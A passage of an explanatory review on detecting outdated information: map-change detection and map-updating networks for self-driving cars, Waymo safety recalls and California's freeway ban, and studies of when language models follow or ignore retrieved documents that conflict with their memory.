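They then trained neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to tell altered maps from accurate ones. Most of the networks received the camera image and a picture of the map drawn from the car's viewpoint. Some also received another program's labels for the road surface, lane lines and crossings in the image. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on changed scenes and the accuracy on unchanged scenes, so guessing would score 50%.

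| What the network received | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 84.4% | 54.3% |
| Map and image, processed separately and compared at the end | 81.1% | 49.6% |
| Map and image, combined from the start | 86.0% | 68.2% |
| Map, image and labels, combined from the start | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| The same, with the map or labels sometimes blanked out in training | 83.8% | 73.4% |

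The top row explains much of the drop from artificial to real changes. A network that never received an image of the road still scored 84.4% on artificial changes. It had learned to spot signs of editing, such as lopsided crossings or unlikely paint patterns. An outdated map has no such signs because it accurately showed a real road when it was made, so the network did little better than guessing on real changes.

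The best network detected 72% of real changes and gave a false alarm in 26% of unchanged scenes. Its likelihood ratio, calculated as in the previous section, is 0.72 / 0.26, or about 2.8. For a square of Pittsburgh on a five-month-old map, one alarm would raise the probability of a change from 0.68% to only 1.9%. Lambert and Hays judged that such a network was still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

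A fleet could make a weak detector more reliable by pooling its cars' alarms. Five alarms at the same square would raise the probability that the map is wrong there to just over half, provided that nothing at the square, such as worn paint, causes false alarms in every passing car.

### Networks that redraw an old map

Even a car that reliably detects map errors still needs a corrected map. Some newer networks produce one from the old map and the sensor data. In *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (2024), Bateman, Xu and colleagues tested such networks at Nuro, a self-driving company. Their network treats the points of the old map as first guesses and adjusts them over several rounds, each time comparing them with the camera and laser data.

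If the maps used in training are always right, a network like this can learn to score perfectly by copying the map and ignoring the sensors. The researchers therefore damaged the training maps by deleting, duplicating or mislabelling some features and shifting or warping others. To test the network, they compared Nuro's 2020 map with its 2023 version and gathered 1,240 scenes from places where the road had really changed. The network received the 2020 map and had to produce the current one.

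The researchers scored the networks by *average precision*, which rises when a network finds features that exist and falls when it draws ones that don't. A perfect score is 100. The network trained only on undamaged maps learned to copy the map it was given, but it still scored 82.4 on real changes because most features in any scene had stayed the same. A network trained with light damage scored 99.3 on artificially damaged maps but 85.7 on real changes. The best setting they tried, which imitated errors of half a metre and half a degree in the car's own position, reached 86.5 on real changes, about four points better than copying.

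The networks coped with small changes, such as a new driveway or a reshaped kerb. When a junction had gained medians or a new road had been built, they mostly returned the old map. In these cases the sensor data contradicts the map most strongly, and copying the old map would probably do the most harm.

Deleting 80% of map features at random during training lowered the network's score on real changes to 60.7. A network trained without a map and then given one in the test scored 69.5. Both did worse than the network that copied the map, so heavier damage in training did not simply shift reliance from the map to the sensors. A plausible explanation is that a network that rarely encounters a usable map in training has little chance to learn which parts to keep.

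### Scoring the changed parts separately

Because copying scores 82.4, ordinary average precision is a poor measure of whether a network can update a map. Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) made the same criticism in *ArgoTweak* and built a dataset to address it. Training and testing a map-updating network requires a triplet for each place: an old map, a current map, and sensor data that matches the current map. Nuro's triplets came from an internal database. Lambert and Hays had published real outdated maps and sensor data from the same places, but no corrected maps of the places that had changed.

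Wild and colleagues made pairs of outdated and current maps by hand. For 697 training scenes and 102 validation scenes, they edited accurate maps into realistic out-of-date versions. For 111 test scenes, they used real outdated maps from Lambert and Hays's collection and drew the missing current maps.

The researchers labelled every change at the level of single map elements, such as a stretch of lane or a crossing. An element can be added or deleted, or its shape, markings, type (such as a bus lane) or connections to other lanes can change. Some changes fit more than one label. For example, a widened lane could count as one lane with a new shape, or as an old lane deleted and a new one added. To settle such cases, annotators may use "added" and "deleted" only if the layout of connections between lanes has changed. A widened lane is therefore a change of shape, while a new merge involves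 added elements.

In their first experiment, they trained the same network on four kinds of old map and scored it in the ordinary way. It scored 73.5 with random noise, 71.5 with random deletions and shifts, 76.7 with scripted edits in the style of Lambert and Hays, and 77.7 with hand-made maps. Without an old map, it scored 39.4. The four scores are close, but the maps that the networks drew were very different. The network trained on noise made only small corrections of shape. The one trained on scripted edits was too biased towards changes in lane markings, and only the one trained on hand-made maps learned to redraw complicated changes. However, the networks trained on artificial maps kept unchanged areas more stable.

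Wild and colleagues then introduced two scores that show these differences. The coarse one, mACC, measures how accurately the network reports whether a scene contains a given kind of change. It averages the accuracy on scenes with and without that change, then averages across the kinds of change, so guessing again gives 50%. The fine one, mAPC, is a form of average precision that counts an element only if the network draws it in roughly the right place and gives it the right change label. Each kind of change has equal weight, however rare it is.

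A network trained on additions, deletions, shapes and markings could often tell that something in the scene had changed, scoring 64.6% on mACC, but it seldom drew the change correctly, scoring only 8.7 out of 100 on mAPC. Its average precision was 78.5 for unchanged elements and 14.0 for changed ones. Its ordinary score of 78.8 barely reflects this poor performance on changes.

The hand-made maps made test results more trustworthy. A network trained on scripted edits had an mACC 36.0 percentage points lower on real changes than on other scripted edits. For a network trained on the hand-made maps, the drop was 3.5 points. A developer who uses the hand-made maps can therefore expect validation scores to predict performance on real roads fairly well, even if that performance is still poor.

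Researchers still disagree about how the network should use the old map. Bateman and colleagues used the map as a set of first guesses because the alternative, using it as an extra source of information alongside the sensor data, failed their basic tests. Wild and colleagues preferred that alternative because they found it more flexible for large changes, though they acknowledged that starting from the old map can make the output more stable. The two groups used different networks and data, so their results don't show which design copies less from the old map.

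### Combining several drives

Templeton favored making maps in advance partly because software can build them from several drives, in different lanes and directions. *RTMap* does this continuously. Each car maps the road around it as it drives, and a central server combines these maps into a shared one, which later cars receive as their reference.

The server needs to know how far to trust each drawing. Du and colleagues represent every map element by 20 points, and for each point the network gives a position and a typical error in two directions, forwards and sideways. It learns to estimate these errors through a penalty during training. For one coordinate, if e is the size of the actual error and σ is the error that the network stated, the penalty is

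log(2σ) + e / σ

Suppose a point is 0.5 metres out. If the network estimates the error at 0.1 metres, the loss is 3.4, because the second term is large. If it estimates 2 metres, the loss is 1.6, because the first term has grown. The loss is lowest, at 1.0, when the estimate is also 0.5 metres. The loss therefore penalises both overstated accuracy and too much caution.

The server then places each point where it best fits all the drawings and the previous map. Much like a Kalman filter, it gives more weight to positions with smaller reported errors. If one car's reported error is 0.1 metres and another's is 0.3, the first car's position gets nine times the weight.

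Du and colleagues tried this on 15 recordings of places that cars had passed more than once. On straight roads, a standard network that used one drive at a time had an average precision of 37.1. The shared map reached 45.6 after two drives and 57.6 after three. At turns, the figures were 26.0, 45.5 and 55.4. When the researchers combined the drawings without the stated errors, three drives gave only 50.7 on straight roads and 46.5 at turns. Fifteen recordings is a small sample, but the gain appeared both on straight roads and at turns.

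Combining drives in this way assumes that the road stayed the same between them. If a crew moved a lane line after the second drive, averaging would put it between its old and new positions. *RTMap* tries to prevent this by sorting elements into those that still match the road, those that are outdated and those that are new. It averages only the matching elements with the old map.

The sorting is still unreliable. In a test with added and deleted crossings, *RTMap* recognised 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones, while Lambert and Hays's method scored 40.0% and 68.2%. A missed change can leave an outdated element in the shared map, supported by data from several earlier drives. Du and colleagues suggest using the alarms to choose which places the fleet should re-examine. A false alarm then leads to some extra checking, whereas a car that acted on every alarm would distrust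 a correct map about a third of the time.

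## What do recalls and road incidents show?

Waymo's safety recalls include some unusually detailed public accounts of driverless cars misjudging a road. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so a recall usually means updating the software, changing the map or limiting where the cars may drive. A recall covers every vehicle that ran the affected system, which is far more than the number that made the mistake.

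| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a pole standing within the road |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for a flooded lane but not stop |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to an officer directing traffic |

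The first three counts come from Waymo's filings. The last comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and appears to apply to both November recalls.

In each case the map may have been wrong, the perception software may have misread the scene, or the car may have had good information and chosen badly. NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in the first three filings, so readers have to infer it from the descriptions of the defect and the repair.

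### The pole in the alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface
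- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away

The filing doesn't define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. If so, the car may have detected the pole and treated hitting it as acceptable. In that case, the map and the sensors would not have contradicted each other, since neither gave the car a reason to avoid the pole.

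Whether the map was wrong depends on what it was supposed to record. If it was only supposed to show which surfaces a car can drive on, marking the alley as driveable was accurate, and the car should detect the poles with its sensors. Drawing an edge around each pole would then be a workaround for a perception fault that could affect poles anywhere. But Waymo told NHTSA that the update would make the map meet the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that the earlier map didn't. The filing doesn't mention any change to the alley after Waymo mapped it, so nothing in it suggests that the map was out of date.

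Waymo updated the software in all 672 vehicles by 3 June and the map by 6 June. The software repair covers more cases, because a map edge cannot protect a car from a pole that went up after the survey. The map repair still helps if the software misjudges a known pole.

The manoeuvre also mattered, because a car driving down the middle of the alley would probably have passed the pole safely. Tests of ordinary driving could therefore easily have missed the fault.

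### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving.

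In this case the car did detect a possible hazard, and the filing reports no error in the map. The failure was that the car slowed down but didn't stop. Slowing down gave it time for another look, but a car that is still in doubt after that has to stop, because a lower speed does little to make deep water passable. The filing doesn't give the software's confidence that the road was impassable, so it is unclear whether the software underestimated the danger or allowed too much risk.

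Waymo restricted its operations the same day. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the recall, lists updated maps as part of the interim remedy. In its filing, Waymo describes the map changes as a way to keep cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. The map served as a list of permitted roads, and Waymo could remove a road from that list even if the map described it correctly, so the update does not show that the old maps were wrong. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote its letter in May.

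### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

The June 2026 recall covers 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The other seven incidents involved the cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. None caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

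According to the NHTSA filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, which suggests a perception problem. The filing also describes the construction zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about the closures before the cars arrived, but it is not clear whether Waymo did. The filing does not mention the map, so blaming a stale one would be guesswork. Still, part of the remedy was to get better at identifying planned construction zones, so Waymo evidently expected advance information to help. That information is useful only if the car's software receives it and acts on it.

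The stated causes for the Bay Area are harder to separate. Waymo wrote that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the software might have detected the cones but treated another hazard, such as a sudden stop in fast traffic, as the greater danger. Such a choice can be right, but here the software weighed the risks badly. In the second case, the software didn't recognise the closure, so it couldn't weigh it against other hazards.

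Waymo's repair dealt with both possibilities. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be in one, which limits the harm after the first mistake. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and let its remote staff help more. It had not finished deploying the remedy when it first filed the recall on 17 June. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

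### California's freeway restriction

Cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. Rivers reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, according to passages from the filing in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

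On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's DMV permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two recent incidents.

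In the first, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Given the date, these would be among the eight incidents before the software update, and separate from the three on 9 November.

The second incident, on 6 November, involved a *traffic break* on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during one, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on. This slows the traffic behind them and leaves a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or an accident. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

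Even a completely accurate map could be little help in a traffic break. The lanes exist, and the road beyond the police car may be empty. Only the way the police are driving shows that drivers must not overtake, so the software has to recognise what that behaviour means. Hogan attributes the mistake to such software's difficulty with unfamiliar situations.

Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, which Potter lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Tests with trained specialists behind the wheel continued. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not set a date for a decision.

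On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over the closed lanes. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and the choice of action. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

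### How much did the repairs help?

The 11 incidents in October and November show that the June repair did not solve the problem. It is unclear whether the repair reduced the problem, because Waymo's incident counts don't include how many closures the cars passed before and after it.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. The company also points to its record of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether the cars are safe overall, but it doesn't measure how often the closed-lane incidents happen, because none of them caused a collision.

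The incidents cluster on a few days, which suggests why they may be both rare and recurring. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area in May. Three cars entered the closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same road layout, whereas human drivers don't all share the same weaknesses.

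Sharing map changes across the fleet is supposed to prevent such repetition, but a car that fails to recognise a closure can't report it. If that car drives through without trouble, it may even make the lane look open to the cars behind it. Remote staff or a road authority's closure notice could stop the repetition, since neither depends on the car's own perception.

### When the evidence goes out of sight

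Waymo's other November recall began with a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

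Here the car's earlier observation was probably still correct when the view was blocked, because a "stop" signal an officer has just given still applies when the officer passes behind a truck. As with the household objects that Canh and colleagues tracked, losing sight of the officer is different from seeing that the officer has gone. The safe default is for the car to keep following the last instruction until it sees a new one or has good evidence that the officer has left.

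A similar error may have led to an earlier recall over school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and then moved off while the signals were still active. The cars had evidently responded to the bus at first, so they probably had not missed it entirely. In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether Waymo's software update had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had deployed the update.

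In these two recalls, trusting the newest camera frame more could have made the cars behave worse. A truck may block the view of an officer in a single frame, and a bus's flashing lights may be off at the moment the frame is taken.

### Speed limits in European cars

European drivers face a milder form of the problem in *intelligent speed assistance*, which warns them or eases off the accelerator when they exceed the limit. EU Regulation 2019/2144 has required it in all new cars since July 2024. The regulation allows the system to get the limit from road signs, electronic signals from roadside equipment, or a digital map, but doesn't rank these sources.

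A map can lack a temporary speed limit at road works, while a camera system can read a sign meant for the exit lane and apply it to the main road. Always using the camera's reading would fix the first error but cause the second. Software can do better by checking whether the sign applies to the car's lane and whether the map shows an exit nearby.

The regulation also lets the driver exceed the speed that the system suggests, or switch the system off until the car next starts. A driver who can see the sign can therefore override a wrong limit on the spot, whereas an empty robotaxi has nobody on board to do so. The protection is weaker if false warnings are so common that drivers routinely turn the system off.

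## When do language models ignore the documents they are given?

Developers add retrieval to a language model so that current documents can correct its outdated memory. This fails if the model repeats its old answer despite the document. Models also make the opposite error, giving up a correct answer because a document contradicts it. How often each error occurs depends heavily on how the document is written and how the question is worded.

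Fouilhé and colleagues sort such conflicts into three commonly used categories. In a *context-memory conflict*, a document contradicts what the model learned in training. In an *inter-context conflict*, two documents contradict each other. In an *intra-memory conflict*, the model learned inconsistent things in training, so it may answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

### The standard experiment

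Most studies test what a model does when a document contradicts its memory. Researchers ask a question without any document and record the answer. They then show the model a passage that supports a different answer, ask again, and count how often the model gives each answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summed up the counts in a *memorisation ratio*:

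ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

Suppose a model keeps its old answer to 20 questions out of 100, gives the passage's answer to 50, and gives some other answer to the remaining 30. The ratio is 20/70, or 29%. Because the ratio excludes those 30 answers, a model can appear to follow documents well even if the conflict often leads it to give an answer that matches neither its old one nor the passage's.

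The experiment also needs to start from something the model really remembers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for its answer and the background that supported it. They then showed the model that text and asked again. On one set of questions, between 2% and 17% of answers changed, depending on the model. The researchers discarded the questions whose answers changed because the model's memory was not firm.

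The counts do not show which answer the model should have given. Most of these passages are false, because false passages are easy to produce in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues used them as a stand-in for newer information, so they counted it as a failure when a model gave the old answer. Xie and colleagues also considered hijacked tools, so they saw a model's readiness to accept false passages as a safety concern.

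### Why the early results seemed opposed

Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They tested models they had trained to answer questions from a passage, and counted only questions the model got right from the original text.

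A model trained on Natural Questions, a large set of questions people had asked, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It returned the old one in up to 20% of cases. For a model trained on questions about news stories, that figure reached 75%. Old answers were most common for questions the model had seen in training, and the memorisation ratio rose with model size.

Two years later, Xie and colleagues found that chat models readily accepted a contradicting passage if it was the only evidence. They had ChatGPT write a new passage around the false answer instead of swapping names. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and has a royal palace, museums and a mention on a government website.

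Xie and colleagues also tried swapped names on their own chat models, which mostly kept their old answers, so the difference in models does not explain the contrast. A swapped passage still contains clues to the original. For example, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. when a passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. That answer is arguably sensible, since the monument is evidence that somebody has garbled the sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that coherence has the same effect in newer models. When they replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 31 of their models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

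*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) altered details in the passages given to models, such as drug doses, sports records and dates, by small or large amounts. Six leading models replaced a correct answer with the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth or when they had been more confident in their original answer.

Together, these results suggest that whether a model relies on a passage depends on how plausible and coherent it seems. This helps models reject absurd errors but does little to protect against outdated documents, which are usually plausible and coherent because they used to be true.

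### What predicts the winner in newer models?

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that studies have disagreed partly because they put models in different situations. To test this, he asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and for each gave them a one-sentence document with a false answer. In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, he also told the model which source to use.

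| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The percentages are adoption rates, the share of cases in which the model adopted the false answer. When told to use only the document, every model adopted it essentially every time.

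DeepSeek relied on its memory less than its 53.4% figure suggests. About a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither source, so it kept its old answer in only about a fifth of cases.

Once a model had committed to an answer, well-known facts were harder to override. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of the most obscure third of subjects and 72% of the most popular third. For Llama, the figures were 85% and 54%. Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both groups.

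Accepting a document is sometimes sensible, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help. In a related test, Llama switched to the false answer for 83% of the questions it had first got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

The effect of commitment is less certain than the table suggests. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message told it what it had previously said, and 84.0% of the time when its answer was actually in an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, but the later message also began with "New source disagrees" and the single message did not. That warning may account for some of the drop.

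Telling the model that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge instead had the largest effect. This result is the least informative about the model's judgement, because a model can obey the instruction without weighing the sources. The instruction is also of limited use to a developer who does not know in advance which documents will be wrong.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested smaller models whose inner workings can be inspected, and found even less stability. Their main test used false statements about capital cities. Larger models kept the memorised answer more often, though this varied between model families. This is partly because larger models have memorised more. Several of the small models could not name the author of any of the test books without help, so they had no memorised answer to conflict with the false statement.

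Memories of frequently mentioned countries were also harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Further training to turn a basic model into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered reliance on memory by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 points in one version of the Ministral-3 family.

The wording of the question could reverse the outcome. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital when asked a plain question, but gave it in 95% of cases when the question was replaced with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Repetition also mattered. When the false statement appeared twice in a row, every Pythia model followed it at least 85% of the time, even though the second copy added no evidence.

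These tests used raw text, without the formatting that chat assistants normally receive, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so the exact figures may not carry over to everyday use. But a model whose preference changes this much with the phrasing has no fixed level of reliance on documents that a single test prompt could measure.

### Are changing facts harder to override?

Retrieval is most useful for facts that change, such as who holds an office. But in tests with *DynamicQA*, a 2024 dataset, models were least likely to update these facts. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that how often a fact changed predicted resistance to a document more consistently than how popular its subject was. This may be because the training data contained several versions of such facts.

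Another dataset from the same year, *MuLan*, gave the opposite result. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and reproduced both results. On *DynamicQA*, Llama 2 Chat adopted the passage's answer for 73% of fixed facts and 58% of changing ones. On *MuLan*, it updated its answer for 39% of fixed facts and 52% of changing ones.

*DynamicQA* showed the model an altered Wikipedia passage, whereas *MuLan* told it to "imagine" that a fact was different and then complete a sentence. Dey and colleagues therefore tested each dataset with the other's method. With natural-sounding passages, *MuLan*'s changing facts were still the easier ones to update. Under *MuLan*'s method, *DynamicQA*'s changing facts were harder to update in three of the four models, though results on other measures were mixed.

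Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of facts. *DynamicQA* judged whether a fact changes by counting edits on Wikipedia. More than half of its "changing" facts had only two edits, one more than the fixed facts, and the extra edit may have only corrected a mistake. Some of its questions ask who directed a film, which does not change after the film comes out. *MuLan* instead chose types of fact that change over time, which is closer to what retrieval has to deal with.

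Dey and colleagues ran *MuLan*'s test on three sizes of the Gemma 3 model and found that changing facts were easier to update only in the middle size. They conclude that the question is still open, so a developer should not assume that a model will either resist or accept updates to changing facts.

### An old document beside a current one

A search often returns several documents, and some may be out of date. Xie and colleagues found that when one passage agreed with a model's memory and another contradicted it, the model tended to answer from memory. If that memory is outdated, an old web page that agrees with it can cancel the benefit of finding a new one.

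Search results can appear to contradict each other when they don't. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people read parts of the top ten Google results for each question and labelled the kind of disagreement, if any. They had to distinguish conflicting opinions from complementary information. The short extracts on the results page were not enough for this, because they often left out the context needed to resolve a conflict. An agent that reads only those extracts will often lack that context too.

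*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm a single outdated passage does. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, picked out sentences in which a fact had changed, and wrote questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. They told the models the current date and the date of every passage, and instructed them to prioritize the newest information. The table shows results with one current passage and two irrelevant ones, before and after the researchers added the outdated passage.

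| Model | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model responded that it was unsure. Irrelevant passages reduced accuracy far less. Increasing their number from two to six lowered Llama 70B's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

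The order of the passages affected accuracy even though their dates stayed the same. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen did better when the current one came last, scoring 70% compared with 42% when it came first. A model that relied on the printed dates would have scored about the same in either order, so position evidently influenced both models.

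Recognising that a passage was out of date did not always prevent the error. Ouyang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each passage was current. Llama 70B answered 4% of questions wrongly when it judged both passages correctly, and 36% when it identified the outdated passage but not the current one.

Filtering out old documents before the model reads them can also remove current ones. A plain search put an outdated document in the top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Weighting the search towards recent pages cut the share with an outdated document to 50%, but it also cut the share with a current one to 70% because it pushed some correct pages down the list.

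The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so the old and current texts were often nearly identical apart from the changed fact. Old pages on the open web differ more from current ones, which could make them easier to spot.

### Reasoning about change without using it

A model could settle some conflicts between a document and its own memory based on whether the fact is of a kind that changes. If a document lists a new team for a baseball player, the model's memory may well be out of date, but if it lists a new birthplace, the document is probably wrong. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) introduces a dataset, *WikiRecentChanges*, to test whether models make this distinction.

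The dataset contains 2,380 facts that changed in 2025 and about as many that cannot change, such as birthplaces. A language model wrote a short passage for each, either true or false. The tested models were instructed to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to rely on it or on memory. A model that used the distinction between changeable and fixed facts would accept the true updates and reject the false birthplaces.

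Of the six reasoning models, only the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted true updates more often than falsehoods about fixed facts, by 64% to 58%. Qwen-3-8B gave the right answer for 81% of the updated facts but adopted the false answer for 87% of the fixed ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because even GPT-OSS-120B knew only 57% of the fixed facts without help, and a model that never learned a person's birthplace has no basis for rejecting a false one. But Wallat and colleagues report that knowing the answer made little difference to whether a model accepted the passage.

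The researchers then had another language model judge the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering. For updated facts, between 3% and 36% of these texts, depending on the model, used the fact that such information can change to settle the conflict. For fixed facts, the share that considered whether the fact could change was never above 1.3%, so the models almost never argued that a birthplace, for example, cannot change, although that argument would have been most useful there.

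A closer analysis covered 1,000 responses to questions about fixed facts, where the models had been given false passages. In 79% of cases, GPT-OSS-120B considered whether the fact could change, but it used its conclusion in only 3.5%. It pointed out the contradiction in 42% of cases, compared with 17% for Qwen-3-8B, even though the researchers had chosen the sample so that Qwen-3-8B knew half the answers. The smaller model mostly failed to notice the contradiction, while the larger one more often noticed it but did not act on it.

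Wallat and colleagues also told the models the current date and their training cutoff date, and in a further test asked them to pay special attention to whether the answer changes over time. With the full prompt, GPT-OSS-120B considered changeability in about 60% of its reasoning on updated facts, up from 20%. But it accepted falsehoods about fixed facts about as often as before (57.5%, compared with 57.8%).

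The paper concludes that prompting did not improve accuracy consistently, but it did help these models with updated facts. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 64% to 75%, and GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 72%. More than half of each gain came from the two dates alone. The smaller model also accepted slightly more falsehoods about fixed facts, so the prompt seems to have made it more likely to accept what documents say in general.

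Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer. A model may mention that players change teams but choose its answer for some other reason, which would explain why more of this reasoning had so little effect on answers about the fixed facts.

### Do models use dates and source quality?

To judge whether a document is old, a model needs some idea of today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated the year models assume by asking them directly and by analysing their verb tenses. Both methods gave a year close to the end of the data used to train the model as an assistant. Without a date in its context, a model is therefore likely to treat the end of its training as the present, so a page written then may look current years later.

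Extra training on examples with a different year easily changed which year a model gave as the current one, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the new year in only one of eight models. Giving a model the right date may therefore not change all of its behaviour that depends on the date.

A date in the question can still help a model choose between two answers it remembers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as new chief executives and heads of government, and asked who held the post with and without a date. According to a summary of the results in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of knowledge about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, four models preferred the earlier holder in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, although they could still recall the later one. Adding a one-line date brought back the later name in 61% to 81% of those cases.

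Dates on documents have had less consistent effects. Wallat and colleagues told models that a passage came from 2023 or from 2025. The later date fell after most of the models' training had ended, which gave them good reason to suspect that the passage contained newer information. Yet GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about change in 20% of cases with the 2025 date, 36% with the 2023 date and 28% with no date. The researchers suggest that the earlier date may have led models to dismiss the passage as outdated. This test counted only the reasoning, so it does not show whether the date changed the answers.

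Evidence on source quality comes mainly from *DRUID*, a dataset that pairs disputed claims with real web documents. Augenstein reports that models made more use of text from fact-checking sites and of documents published after the claim. She thinks the likely reason is that fact-checkers write in a direct and assertive style, so the preference may not reflect good judgement. References to outside sources, which a careful human reader might look for, had little to do with how much a model used a document, and similarity to the question mattered more.

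These are correlations, so they cannot separate the effect of a publisher's reputation from the effect of its style. A cleaner test would be to attribute the same text to different publishers and see whether the model's answer changes.

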